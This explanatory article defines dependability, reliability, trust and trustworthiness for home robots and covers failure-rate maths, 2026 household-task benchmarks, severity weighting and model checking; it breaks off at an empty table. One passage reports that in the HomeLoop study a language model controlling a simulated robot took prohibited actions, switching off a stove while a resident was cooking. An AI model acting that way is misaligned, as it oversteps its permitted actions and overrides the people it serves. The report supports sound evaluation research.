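# Dependability and trustworthiness of autonomous robots in the home: what the terms mean and how they are assessed

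## What do dependability and trustworthiness mean for a robot in a home?

An autonomous home robot senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and moves through a house without a person steering it. In engineering, dependability is the robot's ability to deliver a service that people can count on with good reason. Although people use "safe", "reliable", "trustworthy" and "trusted" almost interchangeably in ordinary speech, engineers and psychologists distinguish between them because a robot can be one without being the others.

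*The fridge door is open*, a 2014 paper by Dixon, Webster and colleagues, analyses the rules that control a Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray. The German institute Fraunhofer IPA makes the Care-O-bot, and the University of Hertfordshire kept this one in an ordinary house near Hatfield. Each behaviour in the robot's database has a priority between 0 and 90. Answering the doorbell has priority 70, while the five o'clock medicine reminder has priority 50 and is marked as interruptible. If the doorbell rings during the reminder, the robot breaks off and attends to the door. It then runs whichever behaviour has the highest priority among those whose conditions hold at that point, so the reminder runs again only if its own conditions still hold.

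The robot is safe if this change of plan harms nobody, for example by knocking the person over on the way to the door. A robot that froze and dropped both tasks could also be safe. The robot is reliable if it keeps giving correct service over time, one reminder after another. Dependability includes both safety and reliability, and a dependable robot's failures are rare and mild enough for the household to live with. The robot is trustworthy if there is good reason to rely on it, and those reasons may concern the company behind it as well as the machine. It is trusted if the person in the armchair expects the reminder to come, and a person can expect this even of a bad robot.

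Dependability is easier to achieve in a factory, where a fence keeps people away from the moving arm, trained staff know where the stop button is, and the floor layout stays the same from day to day. A home has no fence and no trained operator. Some of the people there are children, and some are frail or forgetful. The person who most needs a reminder may be the least likely to notice that it never came. Furniture moves, and visitors bring dogs. *Behavior Based Description of Dependability*, a 2007 paper on mobile robots by Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin, points out that a system that works well in its specified environment may fail in one it wasn't designed for. Nobody can fully specify a home. Stopping the robot is also less effective than on a production line, because someone could trip over a robot that halts in a dark corridor, and the medicine it was sent to fetch doesn't arrive.

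### How such a robot works, and which ones people own

A robot of this type has three layers, which handle sensing, decisions and movement. The Care-O-bot senses with laser range-finders and stereo cameras, and the Hertfordshire house adds its own sensors that detect an open fridge door or a person on the sofa. The decision layer uses these readings to choose what the robot does. The Care-O-bot chooses by if-then rules. For example, if the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and a flag shows that the user has not yet been warned, the robot goes to the living room, says that the fridge door is open, and sets the flag to true. The movement layer gets the robot to the living room by working out where it is, planning a path and steering around obstacles. A defect in any one layer can spoil the service even if the other two work perfectly. Some newer robots use a controller trained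 on data instead of written rules.

Most robots in homes are much simpler than the Care-O-bot. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37% (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). These are mainly mass-market domestic machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners. The count covers a sample of suppliers, and the federation does not scale it up to the whole industry. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold, for commercial and professional use, and many current applications still need a human operator.

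Humanoid robots for the home have only just gone on sale. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026 and that operators would control it at first. By October, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), NEO was already on sale, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands with touch sensing and force control, but adds that the hardware needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. For now, an assessment of such a robot's service also assesses its remote operator.

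### Dependability and its attributes

The standard vocabulary comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", so a household's confidence in a robot does not make it dependable unless there are grounds for that confidence. The alternative is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Avižienis and colleagues added it because every real system fails sometimes, and the original definition gives no criterion for when a failing system stops being dependable.

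"Acceptable" depends on the use. One missed reminder a month may be tolerable for a vitamin and intolerable for a heart drug, so the same robot with the same record can be dependable in one flat and undependable next door. For this reason the makers have to write down in advance, for a stated environment, how often and how badly each part of the service may fail. Dependability has five attributes:

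- Availability is readiness for correct service. At five o'clock the robot has charge in its battery and its software is running.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service. The reminders keep coming, day after day, without a lapse.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and their surroundings.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, such as a corrupted medicine schedule.
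- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. A technician can change the schedule without upsetting the other rules.

Security adds another attribute, confidentiality, which means that nobody accesses information without authorisation. The attributes can conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example. A home robot that stops at every shadow it cannot identify is less likely to hurt someone, but it will also deliver fewer reminders.

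### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish three terms that most people use interchangeably. A fault is a defect, an error is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a failure occurs when that error causes the user to receive incorrect service.

Suppose a programmer writes the reminder so that the robot sets the flag "user reminded" to true before it speaks. (The Care-O-bot's fridge rule has the safer order, with the flag set last.) The misplaced line is a fault, and it is dormant until the reminder runs at five. The fault then becomes active, and for a second the flag is true although nobody has heard anything. That false value is an error. On a normal day the robot then speaks, which makes the flag accurate and ends the error before it causes a failure. But if the doorbell rings within that second, the robot drops the reminder to deal with the door, and it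 doesn't return to the reminder afterwards because the flag is already true. The failure is that the person never hears the reminder.

Many errors never cause a failure. Whether one does depends partly on redundancy, such as a second program that checks the flag against a record of what the loudspeaker has played, and partly on whether the robot ever uses the faulty value. Faults like this one are also hard to find. A technician who tests the reminder the next morning, with no one at the door, will find that it works. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive if only a rare combination of internal state and outside events activates it, and they note that most faults left in large software are elusive.

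The chain continues beyond the robot, because the failure of one system is a fault for whatever depends on it. The household is a larger system that includes the robot, so the missed reminder is a fault in the household. The person misses the dose unless the household tolerates this fault, for example because the person also keeps a pill organiser marked with the days of the week.

### Rival definitions for autonomous robots

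The vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues suits computers whose designers can specify the service and inspect the internal state. Roboticists have proposed definitions that rely less on a specified service or access to the internal state. Rüdiger and colleagues collect several from the literature, including Badreddin's 1999 definition of dependability as a system's capability to fulfil its mission successfully and safely. They then base their own approach on the robot's behaviour as seen from outside.

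In the formal definition, a robot is a triple (*T*, *W*, *B*). *T* is time, *W* is the set of values that the robot's signals can take (such as position or arm angle), and *B* is the set of admissible trajectories, the paths through *W* that count as proper behaviour. A larger region *S* surrounds *B*, and leaving *S* is catastrophic. The robot is available at a given moment if its state is then within *B*. It is safe if its state always stays within *S*. It is maintainable if, after it leaves *B*, either the robot or a person can steer it back within a finite time. A robot that abandons a medicine reminder and parks harmlessly by the wall has left *B* but remained in *S*, so it is safe but not reliable.

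Rüdiger and colleagues argue that a mobile robot needs only these three attributes. They fold reliability into availability and integrity into safety, and they drop confidentiality because a leak of information does not make a mobile robot less dependable. This goes too far for a robot in a home. A robot that cuts out for 36 seconds in every hour is available 99% of the time but can never finish a task that takes two hours without interruption, so average availability cannot replace reliability. Confidentiality also matters now that some home robots carry cameras. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner and add privacy to the qualities its users need, since some models film the rooms they clean. Somebody also has to draw the boundaries of *B* and *S* for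 a real living room, which is the same specification problem in geometrical form.

Another definition treats dependability as the level of trust that a human operator can place in a robot to work unsupervised for a stated length of time. For a robot that assists an older adult with early Alzheimer's disease, the family would want to know whether they can leave the two alone together for a day. The definition is appealing because it addresses the question families actually have, and because a robot may well be fit to work alone for an hour but not for a weekend. But it assumes that an operator takes over when the time is up, and a length of time alone does not distinguish a robot that would forget a reminder from one that would spill boiling water. It also defines a property of the machine in terms of trust, which is a person's attitude. If "can place" is read charitably as "can justifiably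 place", the definition is the original one of Avižienis and colleagues with a time period added.

In 2003, Dewsbury and colleagues published a model of dependability for domestic systems that focuses more on the user. As Rüdiger and colleagues summarise it, the model has four attributes: trustworthiness (the system behaves as the user expects), acceptability, fitness for purpose and adaptability. It includes acceptability because people will not use a system they find unacceptable. Trustworthiness is therefore part of dependability in one tradition and a near synonym for it in another, so readers have to check which meaning each paper uses.

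### Trust and trustworthiness

The most useful definition of trust for this subject comes from psychology. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who has no medicine to take has nothing at stake in a robot's medicine reminders, so trust in this sense is not involved.

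Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See defined it as an attitude because many things can come between an attitude and an action. Beliefs about the robot shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They call the behaviour reliance. A person may trust the robot to fetch the tablets and still walk to the kitchen because walking is quicker. People can also rely on something they do not trust. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of people who accept the privacy policies of online services they do not trust, because the benefits are hard to resist. An elderly person whose children have installed a robot may similarly rely on it without trusting it.

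Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and they allow that the acceptance may be unthinking, or unwilling when there is no alternative. By this definition, one can measure trust by the precautions a household leaves out. Someone who throws away the pill organiser, for example, trusts the robot with the medicine. For Lee and See, this shows reliance but not what the person feels. Lee and See's psychological definition seems better for a home, because the person who depends on the robot is often not the person who chose it.

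Trustworthiness is a property of the robot and of those who make and run it. Avižienis and colleagues compared it with dependability and found the two essentially equivalent in their goals. Máté and colleagues reviewed 128 works and found no agreed account of what trustworthiness consists of, and they think the equivalence weakens once a system learns. Their model divides trustworthiness into ability, which means that the system dependably does its intended job, and assessability, which is the extent to which people can check this and justify their confidence in it. A robot that has never missed a reminder but keeps no record and gives no sign of what it is doing has high ability but low assessability. A technical specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC also combines these two parts, describing trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable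 way".

Whether trusting a robot includes trusting its makers is more contested. Devitt recalls an old philosophical distinction between reliance and trust, in which we rely on a shelf to hold books but do not trust it, because a shelf has no attitude to its task and cannot apologise. She borrows a model from management research in which trust rests on competence (skills, reliability, experience) and integrity (motives, honesty, character), and suggests that it may be right to demand integrity from the engineers and companies. Máté and colleagues leave out integrity and benevolence as separate parts of trust, since a machine cannot intend good or be honest, though they too would count the good intentions behind a design where people can see them. The disagreement matters little for a vacuum cleaner but a good deal for a robot like NEO, because an operator may be looking into the bedroom,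 and whether the household should rely on the robot then depends partly on the honesty of the operator's employer.

Since trust and trustworthiness are separate, there are four combinations. In the medicine example they look like this:

| | The robot is trustworthy | The robot is not trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The person trusts it** | The person gives up the alarm clock, and the reminders come. | The person gives up the alarm clock, and a reminder is lost whenever the doorbell rings at the wrong second. |
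| **The person does not trust it** | The robot once left in mid-sentence to answer the door, and the person has kept it switched off since. | The person keeps the alarm clock and ignores the robot. |

In the top left and bottom right cells, trust matches the robot's trustworthiness, which Lee and See call calibration. The top right cell is overtrust, which typically leads to misuse, or relying on a machine when it does not merit it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. The bottom left cell is undertrust, which they call distrust. It leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers. In practice, trust and trustworthiness are matters of degree and vary by task. Devitt notes that trustworthiness in one domain does not obviously transfer to another, so a robot's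 good record with reminders is weak evidence that it can carry hot soup safely.

Not everyone separates trust from trustworthiness as this table does. Dixon and colleagues describe trustworthiness as going beyond safety to include whether people perceive the robots "to be safe, useful and reliable" and whether the robots will avoid anything we would find unpleasant or unfriendly. The objection is that this mixes a property of the robot with an opinion about it. A warmer voice could then make the Care-O-bot more trustworthy without any change to its rules, and if a husband liked the robot and his wife did not, it would be both trustworthy and untrustworthy. Máté and colleagues firmly distinguish trust, a psychological state, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats trustworthiness as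 the outcome of an objective assessment against standards and leaves the user's trust outside its scope.

People's perceptions of a robot are better counted as trust than as trustworthiness, because otherwise nobody could say that a household had been fooled into trusting an untrustworthy robot. Dixon and colleagues do have some support for their position. Devitt considers a view on which trustworthiness is relational and rests on one party's judgment of another, and even Máté and colleagues say that trustworthiness is meaningful only so far as it produces appropriate trust. Much of what Dixon and colleagues want can also go into the robot's requirements. For example, an engineer can check whether a robot follows the rule "Do not approach a seated person from behind", whatever anyone thinks of the robot.

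### Verification and validation

Two kinds of checking go with these terms. Verification establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation establishes whether the system, and the requirements themselves, suit the people and the place. Suppose the requirement reads "a ringing doorbell takes precedence over the medicine reminder". With priorities of 70 and 50 the Care-O-bot's rules meet it, and verification succeeds. Whether a parcel should take precedence over a heart tablet is a matter for validation, and the answer is probably no. Avižienis and colleagues would count the late tablet as a genuine failure even though the robot obeyed every rule, since on their definition a service also fails when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. (They reserve the word validation for checking the specification. The wider use, which includes trying the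 robot out with its future users, is more helpful for homes.)

Engineers can verify a robot without running it, by inspecting the code or by mathematical proof, or they can test it by running it and observing what it does. Testing every possible input is generally impractical. Model checking, a form of proof, uses a program to examine every possible run of a model of the robot. An experiment in a house covers only the runs that occur, but it involves the real robot. Dixon and colleagues recommend using both model checking and experiments.

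Verification and validation can also go out of date. Chance and colleagues note that, for systems whose functions change after delivery, some researchers consider design-stage checks insufficient and want monitoring during operation as well. Validation can go out of date even when the software doesn't change. A new baby or a new prescription can make last year's requirements wrong, even if every property the engineers verified still holds.

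## How is a home robot's dependability measured?

Dependability has no single unit. Engineers measure reliability and availability from when a robot breaks down and when it returns to service, while robotics researchers more often report the share of attempted tasks it completes. None of these measures reflects how much harm a failure causes, so severity has to be measured separately.

### Failures over time

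Reliability over time, *R*(*t*), is the probability that a robot which works now will keep working without a break for a time *t*. The simplest model assumes that a working robot has the same small chance of failing in every hour, however long it has already run. This chance per hour is the failure rate, *λ*. In a short interval d*t*, a fraction *λ*d*t* of the robots still working will fail, so *R* shrinks in proportion to its own size, which gives an exponential curve:

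*R*(*t*) = exp(−*λt*)

The mean time between failures, or MTBF, is then 1/*λ*. Availability also depends on the mean time to repair, or MTTR, which runs from the breakdown until the robot is back at work:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose a robot that fetches medicine runs continuously and has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Its failure rate is 0.001 per hour. The chance that it runs without a breakdown is exp(−0.024), or 97.6%, for a day, 84.5% for a week and 48.7% for 30 days. Only 37% of such robots would reach 1,000 hours without a failure, so a household cannot expect trouble-free service for the length of the MTBF.

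If a robot runs for 1,000 hours between failures and a technician takes 48 hours to get it working again, its availability is 1,000/1,048, or 95.4%, and the household does without it for nearly 17 days a year. If the household can fix the same breakdown with a six-minute restart, availability rises to 99.99%, although the robot is no more reliable. For a frail person who lives alone and can't restart it, the relevant figure is 95.4%.

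The constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption for electronics in mid-life. New machines fail more often because of manufacturing defects, and old ones because batteries and gearboxes wear out. Software fits the assumption less well. The misplaced flag in the medicine reminder causes a failure only when the doorbell rings at the wrong second, so the failure rate depends on how many visitors come, and a software update could change it suddenly. Trinh, Cürüklü and Ekström, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, also model the time of a failure with an exponential distribution, but within a network of components through which failures spread. The probabilities in their model depend on settings the designer chooses and on features of the environment outside the designer's control. This is more realistic but requires estimates of many more numbers.

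Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin, in *Dependability of Autonomous Mobile Systems*, raise a more basic objection, that purely probabilistic models ignore how the machine behaves. A light bulb, for example, mostly fails when someone switches it on, which a failure rate per hour of burning does not capture. Even a fault probability of zero would not guarantee the behaviour users expect, because a robot with every part working can still pass too close to someone's feet.

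### Scoring departures from intended behaviour

Rüdiger and colleagues therefore measure how far a robot departs from what it should have done. The intended behaviour, which they call the mission, is a path *w*ₘ(*t*) through the values of the robot's signals, such as its position at each moment. The actual path is *w*(*t*). A function *d*(*t*) converts the gap between the two into a number from 0 (exactly as intended) to 1 (not dependable). Dependability over a mission of length *L* is one minus the average of *d*:

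*D* = 1 − (1/*L*) ∫ *d*(*t*) d*t*, with the integral running from 0 to *L*

For the distance from the intended path, Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin, in *Behavior Based Dependability Estimation*, use

*d*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*a*[(*w*(*t*) − *w*ₘ(*t*))/*w*ₘ(*t*)]²)

where *a* sets how heavily a deviation counts. Suppose a robot should stay 1 metre from the wall during a 100-second trip, and for 10 seconds it drifts to 0.8 metres. With *a* = 10, *d* is 0.33 during the drift and the trip scores 0.97. With *a* = 50, the same trip scores 0.91.

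The full measure can include other quantities on the same scale from 0 to 1, such as lateness and how close the robot came to the edge of its safe region. The score can also be computed during a mission. Rüdiger and colleagues simulated a robot following a hallway, with random noise in its wheel movements to imitate slipping. A particle filter, which tracks many possible positions for the robot and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings, estimated the actual path and predicted the next step. The score stayed above 0.93. A robot that monitored its own score could slow down or call for help before it failed.

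Rüdiger and colleagues argue that the measure makes systems with different missions easy to compare. This seems too optimistic, since the result depends on parameters like *a*, which somebody has to choose. Averaging also hides brief but serious failures. A robot that pins a person against the wall for one second of a 100-second trip can still score 0.99. And many chores, such as clearing a table, can be done in many acceptable ways, so they have no single intended path. The measure is better suited to tracking one robot's navigation over months, where a falling score could reveal a worn wheel.

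A simpler approach is to report physical quantities directly. Cavallo, Limosani and colleagues (2018), in *Design impact of acceptability and dependability in assisted living robotic applications*, tested ASTRO, a mobile robot for older people, in a furnished test apartment of about 120 square metres. Over five trials per route, ASTRO took an average of 18.8 seconds to reach the kitchen, 20.5 seconds with an obstacle in the way, and 29.4 seconds to reach the bedroom. The straightness of its path, meaning the direct distance divided by the distance travelled, was 99%, 94% and 88% respectively. The system located the user with an average error of 0.98 metres, within the designers' target of 2 metres.

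These numbers are easy to interpret, but they measure typical performance rather than how often the robot fails. Five trials are unlikely to expose a failure that happens once in a hundred trips. A robot can also score well and still disappoint its users. The 15 older people who tried ASTRO, for example, thought that it took too long to reach them.

### Success rates and long tasks

For robots that handle objects, the usual measure is the success rate, the number of completed tasks divided by the number of attempts. Long tasks are hard because small chances of failure compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A robot that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 50-step task only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete it 95% of the time, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

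Being able to recover from failures raises the success rate a great deal. If the robot can retry each failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success, it completes the 50-step task 99.5% of the time. But it has to notice that the step failed, and the failure has to be reversible. The robot can try again after dropping a sock, but not after dropping a glass that breaks.

Results from simulated kitchens only loosely fit the argument that failures compound over the steps of a task. The controller in *ZimaBlue* (2026) attempted each task 50 times in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded 78.1% of the time on single skills such as opening a drawer. On longer tasks, it prepared coffee in 22% of attempts and packed identical lunches in 6%, but scrubbed a cutting board in 90%. Some steps are much harder than others, so the number of steps alone doesn't reliably predict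 success.

Some researchers give partial credit, which can make a robot look more useful than it is. Under the scoring rules in *Pixel* (2026), a robot earns 0.8 for carrying a cup from the couch to the bin and 1.0 only if it drops the cup in. A robot that never let go of the cup could average 0.8 with a success rate of zero. In the vacuuming task, a robot that puts the vacuum away without turning it off earns 0.75. A household mostly needs to know how often the robot finishes the whole job, but partial credit helps developers find the step where it gets stuck. *ω-0* (2026) provides this information more transparently by reporting a separate pass or fail for every stage of every trial. For example, its humanoid swept all the paper balls on a bed into a dustpan in 8 of 10 trials.

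### What a sample of trials supports

A success rate from a limited number of trials is only an estimate. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and light industrial tasks, with ten scored episodes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 70% for its true success rate.

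That interval applies only to the same mix of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, which account for 30 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes on the other tasks. Results were worst on the chores: across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

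A perfect test record also leaves a robot's failure rate uncertain. If a robot fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. No failures in 300 trials therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A robot with that record that does ten jobs a day could still fail about once every ten days. After only ten trials without a failure, the rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

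Small differences between robots are even harder to establish. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares two versions of π0.5, a learned controller from the company Physical Intelligence, on four tabletop tasks with real robot arms. One version succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and the other in 67, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.77). A good chance of detecting a real three-point difference would have required nearly 4,000 trials of each version. The trials did reveal a difference in speed, with the median time for a successful trial falling from 34.9 to 26.5 seconds.

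Rare, serious harm is the hardest to measure. Suppose a maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its robot seriously injures someone less than once per million hours. (A standard or regulator may require a different level.) If serious injuries occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of none in *T* hours is exp(−*λT*), which falls to 0.05 when *T* is about 3/*λ*. The maker therefore needs about 3 million hours without a serious injury, or about 340 years of continuous operation by one robot.

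A fleet of 1,000 robots working day and night could accumulate those hours in about four months. If each robot is active for only two hours a day, and only active hours count, the fleet needs just over four years. A single serious injury raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test homes resemble the customers' homes. Few makers will have this much evidence before they sell their first robot, so they also need other kinds.

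### Success rates on household tasks in 2026

The best domestic results come from short tasks that developers have specifically trained the robot to do. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of a real robot on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, such as a kitchen and a bedroom. The researchers trained a separate controller for each task on 200 example runs. When sorting food waste, π0.5 completed 2 of 20 attempts and the best new controller completed 16 of 20. With only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the best controller's success rate is wide, at about 58% to 92%.

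Google DeepMind's newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, shows a similar range. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29% for an earlier model, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from zero. Jobs that involve moving around the home are harder. In *MobiAgent* (2026), a real robot had to open a door, collect and throw away bottles, and clean a table. With the paper's new method, it completed the whole job 20% of the time, compared with 0% for π0.5 without the method.

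Who runs the test also matters, because developers can choose favourable conditions for their own robots. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports a re-evaluation of its controller by the maintainer of the RoboCasa benchmark, covering 50 kitchen tasks with 30 episodes each. The controller succeeded in 354 of 1,500 episodes (23.6%). It moved an object from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 episodes but turned off the stove in only 4 of 30.

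The most relevant test for a buyer is whether a robot can work in a home that is new to it. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested this by having the language model Gemma control a simulated robot in one main house and then in ten others. All 174 combinations of home and task were feasible, since a scripted program could complete them. Gemma passed 42.0%, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results in the main house. Of the 11 tasks it passed in the main house, it failed 9 in at least one other home.

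| Test | Robot and place | Completed | How familiar was the place or task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid, household and light industrial tasks | 61 of 100 | New scenes, after five practice episodes per task in other scenes |
| *HomeLoop* | Simulated robot, everyday assistance and safety | 42.0% of 174 | Ten homes other than the main test house |
| *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* | Simulated robot, kitchen tasks | 354 of 1,500 | A mix of tasks seen and not seen in training |
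| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | Real robot, sorting food waste | 16 of 20 | 200 training runs on the same task |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the robots because the tasks differ so much, but they suggest that current robots are far from the 99% or more that people expect of a household appliance. Factory results can look more encouraging. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The robot took metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in a set order, which is a much narrower job than housework. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, so the precision of the 96% figure is unknown. A result of 24 successes in 25 trials would give a confidence interval of about 80% to 99%, while 960 in 1,000 would give about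 95% to 97%.

A success rate can also include jobs that the robot finished only with human help. If a remote operator steps in on one job out of five, the household may see a success rate of 100% from a robot that can do only 80% of the jobs alone. Makers should therefore report interventions separately, as the number per task or the mean time between them. The second figure is like a mean time between failures (MTBF) that counts each intervention as a failure of autonomy.

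No such figure seems to be public for NEO or for the SeeLight S1, a Chinese household humanoid. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots have entered household testing, and that one prepared breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes. A single success shows that the robot can prepare breakfast, but not how often it succeeds or needs human help.

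### Weighing failures by severity

A count of failures gives them all equal weight, however serious they are. In *HomeLoop*, Gemma took prohibited actions in 15 episodes in the additional homes, after taking none in its main run. When a resident was cooking, it switched off the stove in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested this situation. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes another controller that often failed to sear meat because it tried to turn on the wrong burner, which a success rate counts the same as failing to pick up the pan.

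In *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes*, Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues tried to find out which failures matter most to people. They held four workshops at the University of Nottingham with 9 robotics experts and 16 members of the public, who discussed an imagined robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher. The participants came up with 44 possible failures and placed each on a chart of probability and impact. The researchers converted each position to a probability score and an impact score, both from 1 to 5, and multiplied them to get a risk score of up to 25. They called risk scores below 5 benign, 5 to 13.9 moderate, and 14 or more catastrophic.

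Five failures were benign, 29 were moderate and 10 were catastrophic. Breaking dishes averaged 7.3 and physically harming users 8.8, so both were moderate. Danger to children or pets scored 15, largely because participants thought it more likely. The highest scores included emotional harm (25, from a single workshop), excessive cost (23.3) and a company that doesn't take responsibility for mistakes (22.5). "Catastrophic" here means a high combined score, which differs from its meaning in the definition of safety.

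The scores are useful evidence of what worries people, but they are a poor basis for engineering decisions. The participants were guessing about a robot that did not exist, and many scores came from only one or two workshops. Multiplying likelihood by severity is also misleading when each is rated from 1 to 5. A trivial nuisance that is almost certain (5 × 1) gets the same score as a death that is very unlikely (1 × 5), although real probabilities can differ by a factor of a million. This helps explain why physical harm to users scored below "Robot is inefficient" (15).

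The taxonomy itself instead classifies failures by how people and companies respond to them. Some failures lead people to adapt by keeping their distance while the robot is working, rearranging the room or giving it different jobs. The company may also adapt by retraining its staff or recalling the product. More damaging failures lead people to withdraw. They may keep particular people away from the robot, use it only under supervision, stop using it, or refuse to buy from the company again. Researchers can observe these responses in real homes, and they reveal losses that an injury record leaves out. For instance, a family that will only run the robot while someone watches it has lost most of the benefit of its autonomy. But people respond only to failures they notice. If a robot leaves a gas tap slightly open, people may not change their behaviour until it is too late, so researchers need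 to record physical severity separately.

One way to include severity is to give each type of failure a cost and add up the expected costs:

Expected harm per task = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first type of failure and *c*₁ is the harm it causes. Suppose robot A fails 8 tasks out of 100, and each failure is a late delivery with a harm of 1. Robot B fails 3 out of 100. Two of those failures are also late deliveries, but the third is a hot drink spilled on someone, with a harm of 100. Robot A's expected harm is 0.08 per task and robot B's is 1.02, even though robot B succeeds more often.

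The weights in a weighted sum of failures are hard to choose. The sum also lets a maker offset more scalds with fewer late deliveries, which few households would accept. It seems better to set a separate maximum rate for each class of severity and to compare average performance only among robots that meet all these limits. This also fits the alternative definition of dependability from Avižienis and colleagues, which limits both the frequency and the severity of failures.

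Users need to know how a robot might fail as well as how likely it is to fail. In the user study *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), before a robot tried to put a drink can in a basket, participants read that its estimated success rate was 60% and that it might drop the can on the counter if it failed. Someone might accept that risk with an unopened can but not with a cup of hot tea.

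## How can a household robot's decision rules be checked by mathematical proof?

Model checking can expose a rare fault, such as the misplaced flag in the medicine reminder, before it causes a failure. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the robot's decisions and a precise statement of what the robot should do, and a program checks the statement against every run that the model allows. If the statement is false, the program can print a counterexample, a run that violates the statement.

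*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots, and surveys dozens of attempts to add proof. The 2014 study of the Care-O-bot by Dixon and colleagues is a good introduction to the method because anyone can read the robot's rules.

### States, transitions and runs

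*Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, a 2015 set of slides by Dixon, starts with a simplified robot described by two yes-or-no facts: whether someone is sending it to the kitchen, and whether it is in the kitchen. A state is one combination of these facts, so there are four states. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. If someone sends the robot to the kitchen, it is there in the next state; otherwise it stays where it is. A run is an endless path through the states, and here every run starts with the robot outside the kitchen.

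When the model checker NuSMV tests whether the robot always gets to the kitchen eventually, it returns "false". Its counterexample is a single state repeated for ever, in which the robot is outside and nobody sends it. A model checker negates the property and searches for a run in which the robot never enters the kitchen. This excludes the two states with the robot in the kitchen, and also the state in which the robot is outside and someone sends it, since every transition from there leads into the kitchen. The one remaining state leads back to itself, so a run that breaks the property exists.

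If the search had found no counterexample, that would have proved the property. An endless run through a finite number of states must eventually revisit one, so the program only needs to look for paths that end in a loop, and the search always finishes.

### Always, eventually and next

Engineers write the properties in temporal logic. Dixon and colleagues use three operators, where *A* is any statement that is true or false in a given state:

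- □*A* ("always *A*") means that *A* is true now and in every later state.
- ◇*A* ("eventually *A*") means that *A* is true now or in at least one later state.
- ○*A* ("next *A*") means that *A* is true in the state immediately after this one.

The ordinary logical signs are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "if … then". "Always *A*" (□*A*) means the same as "not eventually not *A*" (¬◇¬*A*). Operators also combine, so □◇*A* means that *A* becomes true again and again without end.

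Dixon gives household examples of three common classes of property:

| Class | Household sentence | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
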